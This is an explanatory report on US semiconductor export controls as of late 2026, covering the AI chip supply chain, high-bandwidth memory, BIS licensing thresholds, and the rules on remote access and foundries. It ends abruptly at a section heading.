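# The scope of semiconductor export controls, and whether they should reach memory and upstream inputs

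## How AI chips are made and how export controls work

Semiconductor export controls are government rules that restrict the sale abroad of computer chips and of the machines, software and know-how for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, introduced the current US controls on China in October 2022. They aim mainly at AI chips, the processors built for training and running AI models. BIS began with finished AI chips and chipmaking tools. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an advanced AI chip, and in November 2026 it added a control on data centres abroad that provide computing to Chinese companies.

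*Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a December 2024 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies three aims behind the rules: to cut China off from advanced AI chips, to stop it from obtaining or making substitutes, and to protect American firms' revenue by allowing sales of less advanced products. The controls extend upstream to serve the second aim, because a country that cannot buy chips may still be able to buy what it needs to make them. There is disagreement about how far upstream they should go. They still do not cover ordinary memory, many tool parts, or much of the servicing that allied firms do in China.

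### From materials to the data centre

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, owns no chip factories. Its engineers design processors such as the H200 using software that comes mostly from two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, and other companies manufacture them.

Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. In a factory called a fab, machines coat the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes under light, and project a circuit pattern onto it. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface, deposit new layers of material and measure the result, and the cycle repeats many times. Japanese companies are strong in both wafers and photoresist. *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned analysis from closelooknet, puts Japan's share of photoresist above 90%, but this figure is best treated as rough.

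A few firms supply the machines. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. According to MacroPolo, a research group that mapped the industry's chokepoints, each one costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. ASML also sells the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that China's advanced fabs rely on. Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan sell much of the equipment for etching and deposition.

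The processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) come from different fabs. TSMC of Taiwan makes Nvidia's processors and, by MacroPolo's count, about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. According to CSIS, SMIC was the only firm in China with a realistic chance of making such processors in late 2024. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) attributes 97% of HBM wafer production to SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory, is some years behind them.

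Packaging is the step that joins separate pieces of silicon, such as a processor and memory, into one working unit. TSMC does this with chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), which sets the processor and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Wang put TSMC's share of world CoWoS capacity at about 90% in *Export Controls and HBM*, a December 2024 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China are large companies in packaging and testing more generally.

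Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro mount the finished chips on boards. Nvidia lists servers with four or eight H100s, the predecessors of the H200. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google then install the servers in data centres. The largest held perhaps 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, according to CSIS.

Some of these steps limit output far more than others. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. They took roughly 80–85% of CoWoS packaging capacity once TSMC had expanded it, and nearly all the HBM in the second half of 2025. Packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by memory, which Epoch AI expects to remain the bottleneck through 2027. Designers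 can get more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers for existing capacity, but for more HBM they have to wait for new production lines. Memory is also the largest cost, and Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% by the end of 2025.

HBM and processors are made in separate factories and joined late in production, so a government can withhold memory from a country that makes its own processors. This matters for Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, which needs a supply of HBM for its Ascend line. Anyone who buys a finished AI chip, however, also gets the HBM inside it.

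### DRAM, NAND and the HBM stack

DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. It stores each bit as a small electric charge and loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps data without power, which suits it to long-term storage, but it is much slower.

HBM is DRAM arranged to provide much higher memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from or write to its memory each second. Ma and Patterson (2026) give ballpark figures in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. A 4,096-gigabyte flash card delivers about 4 gigabytes a second, an ordinary 64-gigabyte DRAM module about 51, and a 48-gigabyte stack of HBM4, the newest generation, about 1,638.

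HBM is fast because it has many connections to the processor. Ordinary DRAM sits on separate chips and reaches the processor through fairly narrow channels on the circuit board. To make HBM, a manufacturer stacks several DRAM dies (a die is one piece of silicon circuitry) and links them with through-silicon vias, which are tiny vertical wires through the silicon. A base die at the bottom of the stack holds logic circuits and passes data between the stack and the processor. Because the stack sits right beside the processor, the interposer can carry far more wires between them than a circuit board could.

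Ma and Patterson's table of HBM generations lists 1,024 data pins for a stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, with each pin carrying up to 6.4 gigabits a second. That gives 819 gigabytes a second per stack (1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8 bits per byte). An H100 uses five stacks, though it runs them somewhat below that maximum. HBM4 doubles the pins to 2,048, and the tallest stacks now hold 16 dies, up from four in the first generation of 2013.

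SK Hynix developed that first generation with the American chip designer AMD, and it was first used in 2015, in a graphics processor for video games. Every major AI chip maker, including Huawei, now uses HBM. An HBM stack consists of DRAM dies, so a company that cannot make good DRAM cannot make good HBM. Wang therefore expected the older US limits on advanced DRAM production to slow China's progress on HBM. This dependence on DRAM also complicates any attempt to control HBM without controlling ordinary memory.

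### Why bandwidth sets the speed of a language model

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the user's prompt together, so it can use each of the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, for many tokens each time it reads them from memory. In the second, called decode, the model writes its response one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights again for each token. Prefill is therefore usually limited by how fast the processor can calculate, and decode by how fast the chip can read from memory.

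Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, derive from this a simple upper limit on the speed of a single reply:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 140 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can read all the weights and produce a token about 24 times a second (3,350 ÷ 140). An H200 reads 4,800 gigabytes a second, which gives about 34 tokens. Counting only the weights is reasonable for short exchanges, because *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) puts everything else the chip moves for one token of such a model at under 1.4 gigabytes.

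| | H100 (SXM version) | H200 (SXM version) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Listed 16-bit computing speed | 1,979 teraflops | 1,979 teraflops |
| Ceiling, 70 billion weights at 16 bits | 24 tokens/s | 34 tokens/s |
| Ceiling, 70 billion weights at 4 bits | 96 tokens/s | 137 tokens/s |

Nvidia lists the same computing speed for the H100 and H200, so the H200's advantage of about 43% comes entirely from its memory. Faster arithmetic would not raise the maximum speed at which either chip can generate a single reply. Patel and Singh estimate that a single reply needs one or two operations for each byte that arrives from memory. An H100 could carry out roughly 300 in the same time. An export rule based only on computing speed would treat the two chips the same.

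Software can also raise the limit. Storing each weight at 4 bits instead of 16 cuts memory traffic to a quarter and so quadruples the limit on either chip, a much bigger gain than the step from the H100 to the H200. A country short of fast memory can recover some of the lost performance this way.

The H100's figure of 24 tokens a second is partly theoretical, because the model's 140 gigabytes of weights do not fit in the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory. Two H100s could each hold half the model and read their halves in parallel, which would raise the limit to about 48 tokens a second. The weights barely fit on an H200, and memory must also hold the key-value cache, a record of the conversation so far. For a Llama model of this size, Patel and Singh calculate that the cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes at 128,000.

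Real chips often fall well short of the limit. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests on models of 7 to 8 billion weights, generating one reply at a time. The H100 reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth, while the L4, a much slower Nvidia chip, reached 81%. The H100 reads models that small so quickly that fixed delays probably take up much of the time, so the result may not carry over to a model ten times larger. It still shows that extra bandwidth can add less speed than the formula predicts.

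Operators also usually serve many users at once. They group requests so that each weight the chip reads is used for all of them, which raises total output far above 24 tokens a second, although no single user gets more than that. Grouping requires memory capacity as well as bandwidth because each user needs a separate cache. In Nvidia's preliminary figures, the H200 ran a 70-billion-weight Llama model 1.9 times as fast as the H100, more than its extra bandwidth alone would explain. The H200 was handling 32 requests at once in that comparison, and the H100 was handling eight.

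According to Ma and Patterson, training is closer to prefill because it processes many tokens together, and arithmetic often limits its speed. A shortage of fast memory should therefore hurt a country most when it runs models for many users. Models that reason at length before answering or work over long documents increase the need for fast memory.

### How a US export control works

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter first has to determine whether the regulations cover an item. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover everything inside the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. Goods made abroad can also be covered in two main ways, one based on the American parts in a product and the other on the American technology used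 to make it.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product falls outside the regulations if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value for most destinations, including China, or 10% for a few, such as Iran. Suppose a machine built in Japan sells for $10 million and contains $2 million of controlled American parts. Its American share is 20%, so under this rule the regulations would apply to a sale to Iran but not to a sale to China. For certain advanced chipmaking tools going to China, however, BIS sets the threshold at zero, so one controlled American chip inside the tool can be enough to bring it under the regulations.

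Under the foreign direct product rule, set out in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad is subject to US export regulations if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. The item need not contain any American parts. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed, which it could do because TSMC's fabs depend on American machines. BIS now applies the rule to HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix for the same reason.

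In December 2024 BIS extended the same logic to any listed chipmaking tool that contains a chip made with American equipment. CSIS judged that this could in principle cover every chipmaking tool in the world, even one a Chinese firm built with Chinese chips. BIS exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls, chiefly Japan and the Netherlands. CSIS did not expect Chinese firms in China to comply. It thought the rule would mainly constrain companies in allied countries, because those companies have more to lose from breaking US law.

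Whether an item covered by the regulations needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The Commerce Control List classifies items by type, and each entry has an item code, formally an Export Control Classification Number. In 3B001, for example, the 3 stands for electronics, the B for production and test equipment, and the last three digits identify the entry, in this case a group of advanced chipmaking tools. The letters D and E mark software and technology. AI chips fall under 3A090. Anything covered by the regulations but not on the list is labelled EAR99 and can usually be shipped without a licence unless the buyer or the intended use is a problem.

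When the regulations require a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a stated policy. For advanced chips and HBM bound for China, that policy has usually been a presumption of denial, which means that officials refuse the licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. In practice this is close to a ban, although the government can relax it without rewriting the list. A licence exception allows a sale that would normally need a licence to go ahead without one if it meets set conditions. The December 2024 package created one for certain chip factories, called Restricted Fabrication Facility.

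A country-wide control requires a licence for every sale of an item to a given country, whoever the customer is. The control on advanced HBM applies in this way to China, Macau and the other countries in BIS's 24-country group D:5, all of which are under US arms embargoes. It also covers purchases made abroad by companies headquartered in those countries. For example, a Samsung HBM stack made in South Korea needs a US licence if it is sold to a Huawei subsidiary in Vietnam. The stack is subject to US regulations because Samsung makes it with American machines, and the sale needs a licence because Huawei is headquartered in China.

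End-use and end-user controls depend on what the customer does with the goods or who the customer is. BIS applies them to goods with many harmless uses. Less advanced HBM may go to China if the seller deals directly with a final user who is not putting it into AI chips. BIS treats a wide range of chipmaking tools similarly, because the same machine can often make both old and advanced chips. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is another example. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule as requiring a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to bring remote use into line with the controls on physical shipments.

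End-use controls block less legitimate trade than country-wide ones, but they depend heavily on what the seller knows. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others had kept buying American equipment through shell companies and partner firms that deceived the exporters. A country-wide control leaves less opportunity for such deception because the seller needs to know only the destination and the owner, though a smuggler can lie about those too.

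The Entity List names foreign organisations. Sellers need a licence to supply them with items covered by the regulations, and BIS usually refuses it, even for goods that other customers in the same country could buy freely. BIS added 140 names in December 2024. To some entries it adds a footnote that applies a broader foreign direct product rule, which cuts the listed company off from a wider range of foreign-made tools than unlisted companies in the same country. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but it suspended the extension that November during trade talks with Beijing. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, unlisted subsidiaries can often buy goods that their listed parents cannot.

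### Limits on buying from a firm

The Pentagon keeps a list of companies that it links to China's military, called the Section 1260H list. Unlike the Entity List, it governs purchases by the US government. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports that a ban on direct defence contracts with the listed firms took effect on 30 June 2026. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*, counts 188 entities on the updated list, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu.

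The Pentagon put the memory maker CXMT on the 1260H list in January 2025 and kept it there after a review in June 2026, and CXMT has since sued to be removed, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). The listing closes off defence contracts and may hurt the company's reputation, but it does not stop American or Japanese toolmakers from selling CXMT machines. An Entity List entry would require a licence for those sales wherever US rules covered the machine, but CXMT was not on that list as of February 2026, according to AI Frontiers. At that time, its purchases of foreign tools were subject only to the controls on particular items and uses.

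### Compute governance

Compute governance means overseeing AI by regulating or monitoring the computing hardware it needs. Its advocates favour controlling hardware because advanced chips are physical objects that come from few suppliers, whereas software is easy to copy. Export controls are one form of compute governance, and the United States uses them to keep an advantage over China.

Safety proposals would use the same hardware for other purposes, such as checking that no country, including the United States, is training a model beyond an agreed limit. The two purposes can require different rules for the same component. A government trying to slow a rival's chip production needs to withhold HBM, while the parties to a safety agreement might only need to know how much HBM exists and where it has gone.

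## Which chips, memory and computing services need a licence

BIS decides whether an AI chip needs a licence mainly by its computing power, and it has expanded the rules in stages. The October 2022 rule covered the fastest chips, and a revision a year later added slower models that Nvidia had designed to stay just outside the original limits. BIS added HBM to the controls in December 2024. In January 2026 it made licences to sell the H200 to China easier to get, but in November it restricted renting AI chips to Chinese companies.

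### Computing power and density

The October 2022 rule created two entries on the Commerce Control List, 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. A chip fell under 3A090 only if it reached both a threshold for computing power and a connection speed to other chips of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded by selling customers in China the A800 and H800, which kept the computing power of its best chips but had slower connections.

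BIS closed that route in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the connection limit. The thresholds now use two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, using whichever bit length gives the highest result. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with transistors from roughly the 16-nanometre generation or later.

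| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, upper tier | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a, upper tier | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, lower tier | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, lower tier | 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The density test makes it harder to build a powerful system out of many small chips that each stay below a TPP of 4,800. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 has a density of 6.7 if its logic covers 300 square millimetres, which puts it in the upper tier. If the logic covers 800 square millimetres, the density is 2.5 and the chip is outside 3A090.

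The Notified Advanced Computing exception lets exporters send some of the less powerful chips to China without a licence after notifying BIS. 3A090 does not cover chips with a total processing performance below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as many gaming processors. The 2023 revision also extended the chip control from China and Macau to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include much of Central Asia and the Middle East.

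The H200 is far above these thresholds. Nvidia lists its 16-bit speed as 1,979 teraflops, which is double its speed when it can't skip some of the zeros in the data. BIS counts the lower speed, about 989.5 teraflops, so the TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. The processor measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.

Neither measure includes memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just short of the lower tier. Yet the H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, all of which the chip must read to generate each token of a single reply. This limits the H20 to about 29 tokens a second and the H100 to 24, although the H100 has more than six times the computing power.

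The Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20 chip outside the published thresholds. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, records new restrictions in April 2025 on certain companies' AI chips. Officials imposed these restrictions by letter. Nvidia disclosed that its letter required a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed.

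### The January 2026 rule for the H200

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to ship upper-tier chips to China under a presumption of denial. It then published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* in the Federal Register (2026), citing the security benefits of American leadership in AI. Applications now get case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

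The H200 is at about three-quarters of each limit, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which BIS also names as eligible, is much closer to them, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both.

BIS therefore already uses memory bandwidth as one of its published tests for chips. The test affects how officials review a licence application, but not whether the exporter needs a licence. Bandwidth alone can decide how an application is reviewed, because four stacks of HBM4 running at 1,638 gigabytes a second each would put a chip just over the limit, however slow its processor.

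A designer could not get a chip's bandwidth under 6,500 by moving some of the memory off the package, because the definition of bandwidth includes both HBM inside the package and ordinary graphics memory outside it. It also includes any other link between the chip and DRAM, unless the exporter has already reported that link as part of the chip's connection speed.

Several conditions protect American customers. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users. For each chip model, the computing power it ships to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau, or a third of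 the combined total.

The conditions also exclude military and intelligence users and require the buyer to screen its customers so that such users cannot reach the chips remotely. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A cloud company that receives the chips needs BIS's agreement to pass on model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence application. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips to confirm their specifications.

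Only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau qualify. An application to ship H200s to China directly from Taiwan, where TSMC makes the processors, still faces a presumption of denial, so the chips have to pass through the United States first. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that on 14 January the White House announced a 25% tariff on imported chips in the same performance range. Chips for American data centres are exempt. The president linked the tariff to an earlier plan to allow H200 sales in return for 25% of the revenue.

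### HBM sold separately

BIS brought memory under 3A090 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), and exporters had to comply from 31 December 2024. The new entry, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. This density is the bandwidth of a stack divided by the area it occupies. DRAM that exceeds the threshold counts as HBM even if it does not follow the industry's HBM standard.

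The H200 uses HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. Micron lists its HBM3E stack with a bandwidth of about 1,200 gigabytes a second and a footprint of 11 by 11 millimetres, or 121 square millimetres. Its bandwidth density is therefore about 9.9 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, almost five times the threshold. An HBM4 stack would have to cover more than 800 square millimetres, about the size of the H200's processor, to fall below the threshold.

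The control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) covers fewer countries than the one on AI chips. It applies to Macau and group D:5, but not to the other countries in groups D:1 and D:4. A buyer in Kazakhstan, for example, can usually buy HBM without a licence but needs one for an H200. BIS presumes it will deny licences to Chinese companies and grant them to foreign companies operating in China, so a Korean firm with a packaging plant there should normally get one.

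Some older HBM can go to Chinese customers without a licence. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* covers stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An HBM2 stack delivers about 256 gigabytes a second from roughly 92 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.8, which is high enough to be controlled but low enough for the exception. HBM3E is far too dense to qualify.

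The conditions are meant to keep this older memory out of AI chips. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a close partner country, with no Chinese parent. It must sell directly to the company that designed the chip the HBM will go into and ship directly to the site that will package the two together. Sales to distributors do not qualify, and neither does packaging at a Chinese site that also makes advanced chips. The finished product must normally stay below the 3A090 thresholds for chips.

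The check after packaging depends on who owns the packaging site. A packager from the United States or a partner country confirms in writing that it used the HBM and sent the product to the named designer. Any other packager, including a Chinese one, must return the finished chips to the HBM seller, which counts the stacks before sending the chips to the customer. If the count is off by more than 1%, the seller must stop further shipments to those parties until it resolves the discrepancy. If it cannot, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of finding it. On an order of 10,000 stacks, up to 100 could go missing without halting shipments.

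### HBM inside a finished chip

When HBM is packaged with a processor, BIS classifies the whole product as a chip and does not apply 3A090.c. An H200 needs an export licence because of its computing power, and that licence also covers the six stacks of HBM3E inside. If BIS approved 500,000 H200s for China, the shipment would include about three million stacks, but a Chinese chip designer would need a licence to buy the same stacks separately, which BIS would probably refuse.

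The treatment of installed memory also matters for chips below the 3A090 thresholds. The H20 contains 96 gigabytes of HBM3, which would need a licence on its own, but the published rules did not require one for the H20 itself. Officials had to write to Nvidia to stop its sale. The gap also gives buyers a reason to acquire finished chips and remove the memory, if they can do so without damaging it.

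### Ordinary DRAM and NAND

BIS has no comparable control on ordinary DRAM or NAND flash. A chip of GDDR7, the fast DRAM in recent graphics cards, delivers about 128 gigabytes a second from a package of roughly 168 square millimetres, a bandwidth density of about 0.8 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. The DRAM in servers and phones has a much lower density. 3A090.c does not cover NAND at any speed. A Chinese server maker can therefore usually buy DRAM and solid-state drives from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron without a licence.

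A licence can still be necessary because of who the buyer is. Huawei is on the Entity List, and the foreign direct product rule used against it in 2020 covers many foreign-made goods besides processors. In June 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier, BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million for supplying Huawei with sensors and automotive software made in Germany. The goods were not AI hardware, but the rule covered them because of the equipment two Bosch subsidiaries had used to make them. Ordinary memory for Huawei can need a licence for the same reason.

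BIS restricts the machines used to make advanced DRAM and NAND, so its controls on ordinary memory affect what Chinese companies can produce much more than what they can buy.

### Chinese-owned companies abroad

A licence requirement based only on destination would let a Chinese company order AI chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS addressed this in November 2023 by requiring a licence for any company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there, wherever the chips were going. A later rule created doubt about whether the requirement was still in force.

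The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere. It sorted countries into three tiers and limited how much computing power the middle tier could import. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the basic quota as 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The rule also controlled the weights of certain AI models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations.

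That text included the older requirement for Chinese-owned companies, which the AI Diffusion Rule had moved to a different section, so some exporters asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement too. On 31 May, BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement had applied throughout. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) added in June that it extends to computers and other products containing upper-tier chips.

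BIS said in the guidance that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules could keep using and servicing their existing hardware until further notice. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) warned that exporters might have accidentally broken the law during the previous year, and described BIS's reference to voluntary disclosure as a possible sign of stricter enforcement.

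### Rented computing

The requirement for Chinese-owned companies applied to chips they bought. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy H200s for its Malaysian subsidiary, but it could rent time on a Malaysian company's H200s without one. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this distinction to a 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export. The January 2026 conditions on remote users of the H200 had already begun to depart from that position.

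In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS left the principle in place and controlled the hardware instead. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Knowledge in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. Officials review applications case by case.

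"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. That is about 95 servers with eight chips each, and less than 1% of the roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips in the largest data centres of 2024.

The limit still allows substantial training runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s to train its V3 model in 2024. The H800 has the same computing speed as the H200, so 757 H200s could complete the same amount of training in about five months. That would be slow by current standards, but whether the limit achieves BIS's stated aim of preventing Chinese companies from training advanced models abroad depends on what counts as advanced.

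According to Morrison Foerster, the 12 million limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work between them as one system. A customer might still be able to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers. This would be awkward for training, which needs chips to exchange data constantly, but much easier for running a finished model, because each site can hold its own copy and serve its own users.

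A data centre operator that buys chips for local users also needs a licence if it later begins providing more than the limit to Chinese companies. Centres that were already doing so before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable. Suppliers also cannot rely on the de minimis rule, so controlled American chips remain controlled when built into a foreign-made server.

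The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS says these do not pose the same security threat. A Chinese retailer could rent more than 758 H200s to recommend products, but the operator would need a licence to let it train a language model on the same chips. The operator may find it hard to check which the customer is doing.

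HBM sold as a separate item is also outside the data-centre control, which covers the rest of 3A090. This makes little practical difference to operators, because they buy HBM inside finished chips, but it does mean that memory does not count towards a data centre's limit, which is 758 chips whether the chips are H100s or H200s.

### Five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The requirement applies to any quantity, whether or not any of the customers are Chinese. A Malaysian cloud company that wants eight H200s for Malaysian users now needs a licence.

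Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in these five countries if BIS receives the required reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. An American cloud provider can therefore stock a data centre in Singapore more easily than a local competitor can. The exemption covers only the country requirement, so the American provider would still need a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, and BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion.

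### Foundries, packagers and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

A Chinese company might also avoid the chip controls by designing a chip and having a foreign foundry make it. The foundry knows what it is manufacturing but may not know who will use it. In January 2025 BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in the upper tier of 3A090 and is meant for data centres, unless they show otherwise.

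Chips from designers that BIS has approved or authorised can avoid the presumption. The 2025 rule gave other designers several ways to overcome it. For instance, an approved packaging company could confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The November 2026 rule removes some of these ways for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips, which now include Singapore and Malaysia. It can also remove them for designers whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. A small design firm in Singapore may therefore find it harder to get an advanced chip made, even one unrelated to AI.

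The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the worldwide licence requirement, the country quotas and the item code for AI model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so it can still claim authority over chips made in Taiwan or South Korea for customers in any country.

The table below shows the licence requirements as of December 2026. "Chinese companies" means companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there.

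| Item or service | What needs a licence | What is omitted |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and the computers containing them | Chips above the TPP and density thresholds, for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (with some exceptions) and for Chinese companies anywhere | Chips below the thresholds, however fast their memory, unless BIS has notified the maker by letter |
| H200 and similar chips for China | Every sale, with case-by-case review below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s if the exporter meets the conditions | No general exemption |
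| HBM sold separately | Stacks above 2 GB/s per mm², for D:5 countries, Macau and Chinese companies anywhere | Most sales to other buyers, and stacks below 3.3 GB/s per mm² that meet the conditions of the exception |
| HBM packaged with a processor | Only what the finished chip requires | Any separate test or limit for the memory |
| Ordinary DRAM and NAND | Sales to certain buyers, such as Huawei, or for prohibited uses | Most other sales, including those to Chinese server and phone makers |
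| Rented computing | Advanced chips for data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H200s) to Chinese companies | Smaller amounts and commercial recommender systems |
| Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Sales of any size | Sales to companies headquartered in the United States, with regular reports |
| Advanced logic chips made for outside designers | Chips that the foundry or packager must presume to be AI chips, where the destination or buyer requires a licence | Chips from approved or authorised designers, and chips shown to fall outside the upper tier |
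| AI model weights | Some transfers of weights trained on chips sold under the January 2026 rule, which need BIS's permission | The general control in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has withdrawn |

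## Which chipmaking tools, parts and materials need a licence

BIS divides chipmaking tools into two broad groups. Machines that are useful only for advanced chips, most of them listed under 3B001, need a licence for every customer in China, which BIS normally refuses. General-purpose machines, many of them listed under 3B993 and 3B994, are also used in older fabs and need a licence only for certain buyers and uses. Most of the current lists date from December 2024. The changes that Morrison Foerster describes in the November 2026 rule concern chips, foundries and data centres, not tools.

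The Netherlands and Japan have their own lists. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of tool in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed in September with ASML's newer immersion machines and some deposition tools. Both 2023 lists went beyond the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multinational agreement on sensitive exports, although CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes the two governments as unable to control anything outside it. Each addition beyond the arrangement needs its own national regulation. Japan lacks broad powers to restrict sales to particular companies, according to AI Frontiers.

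### How one chip can bring a foreign tool under US authority

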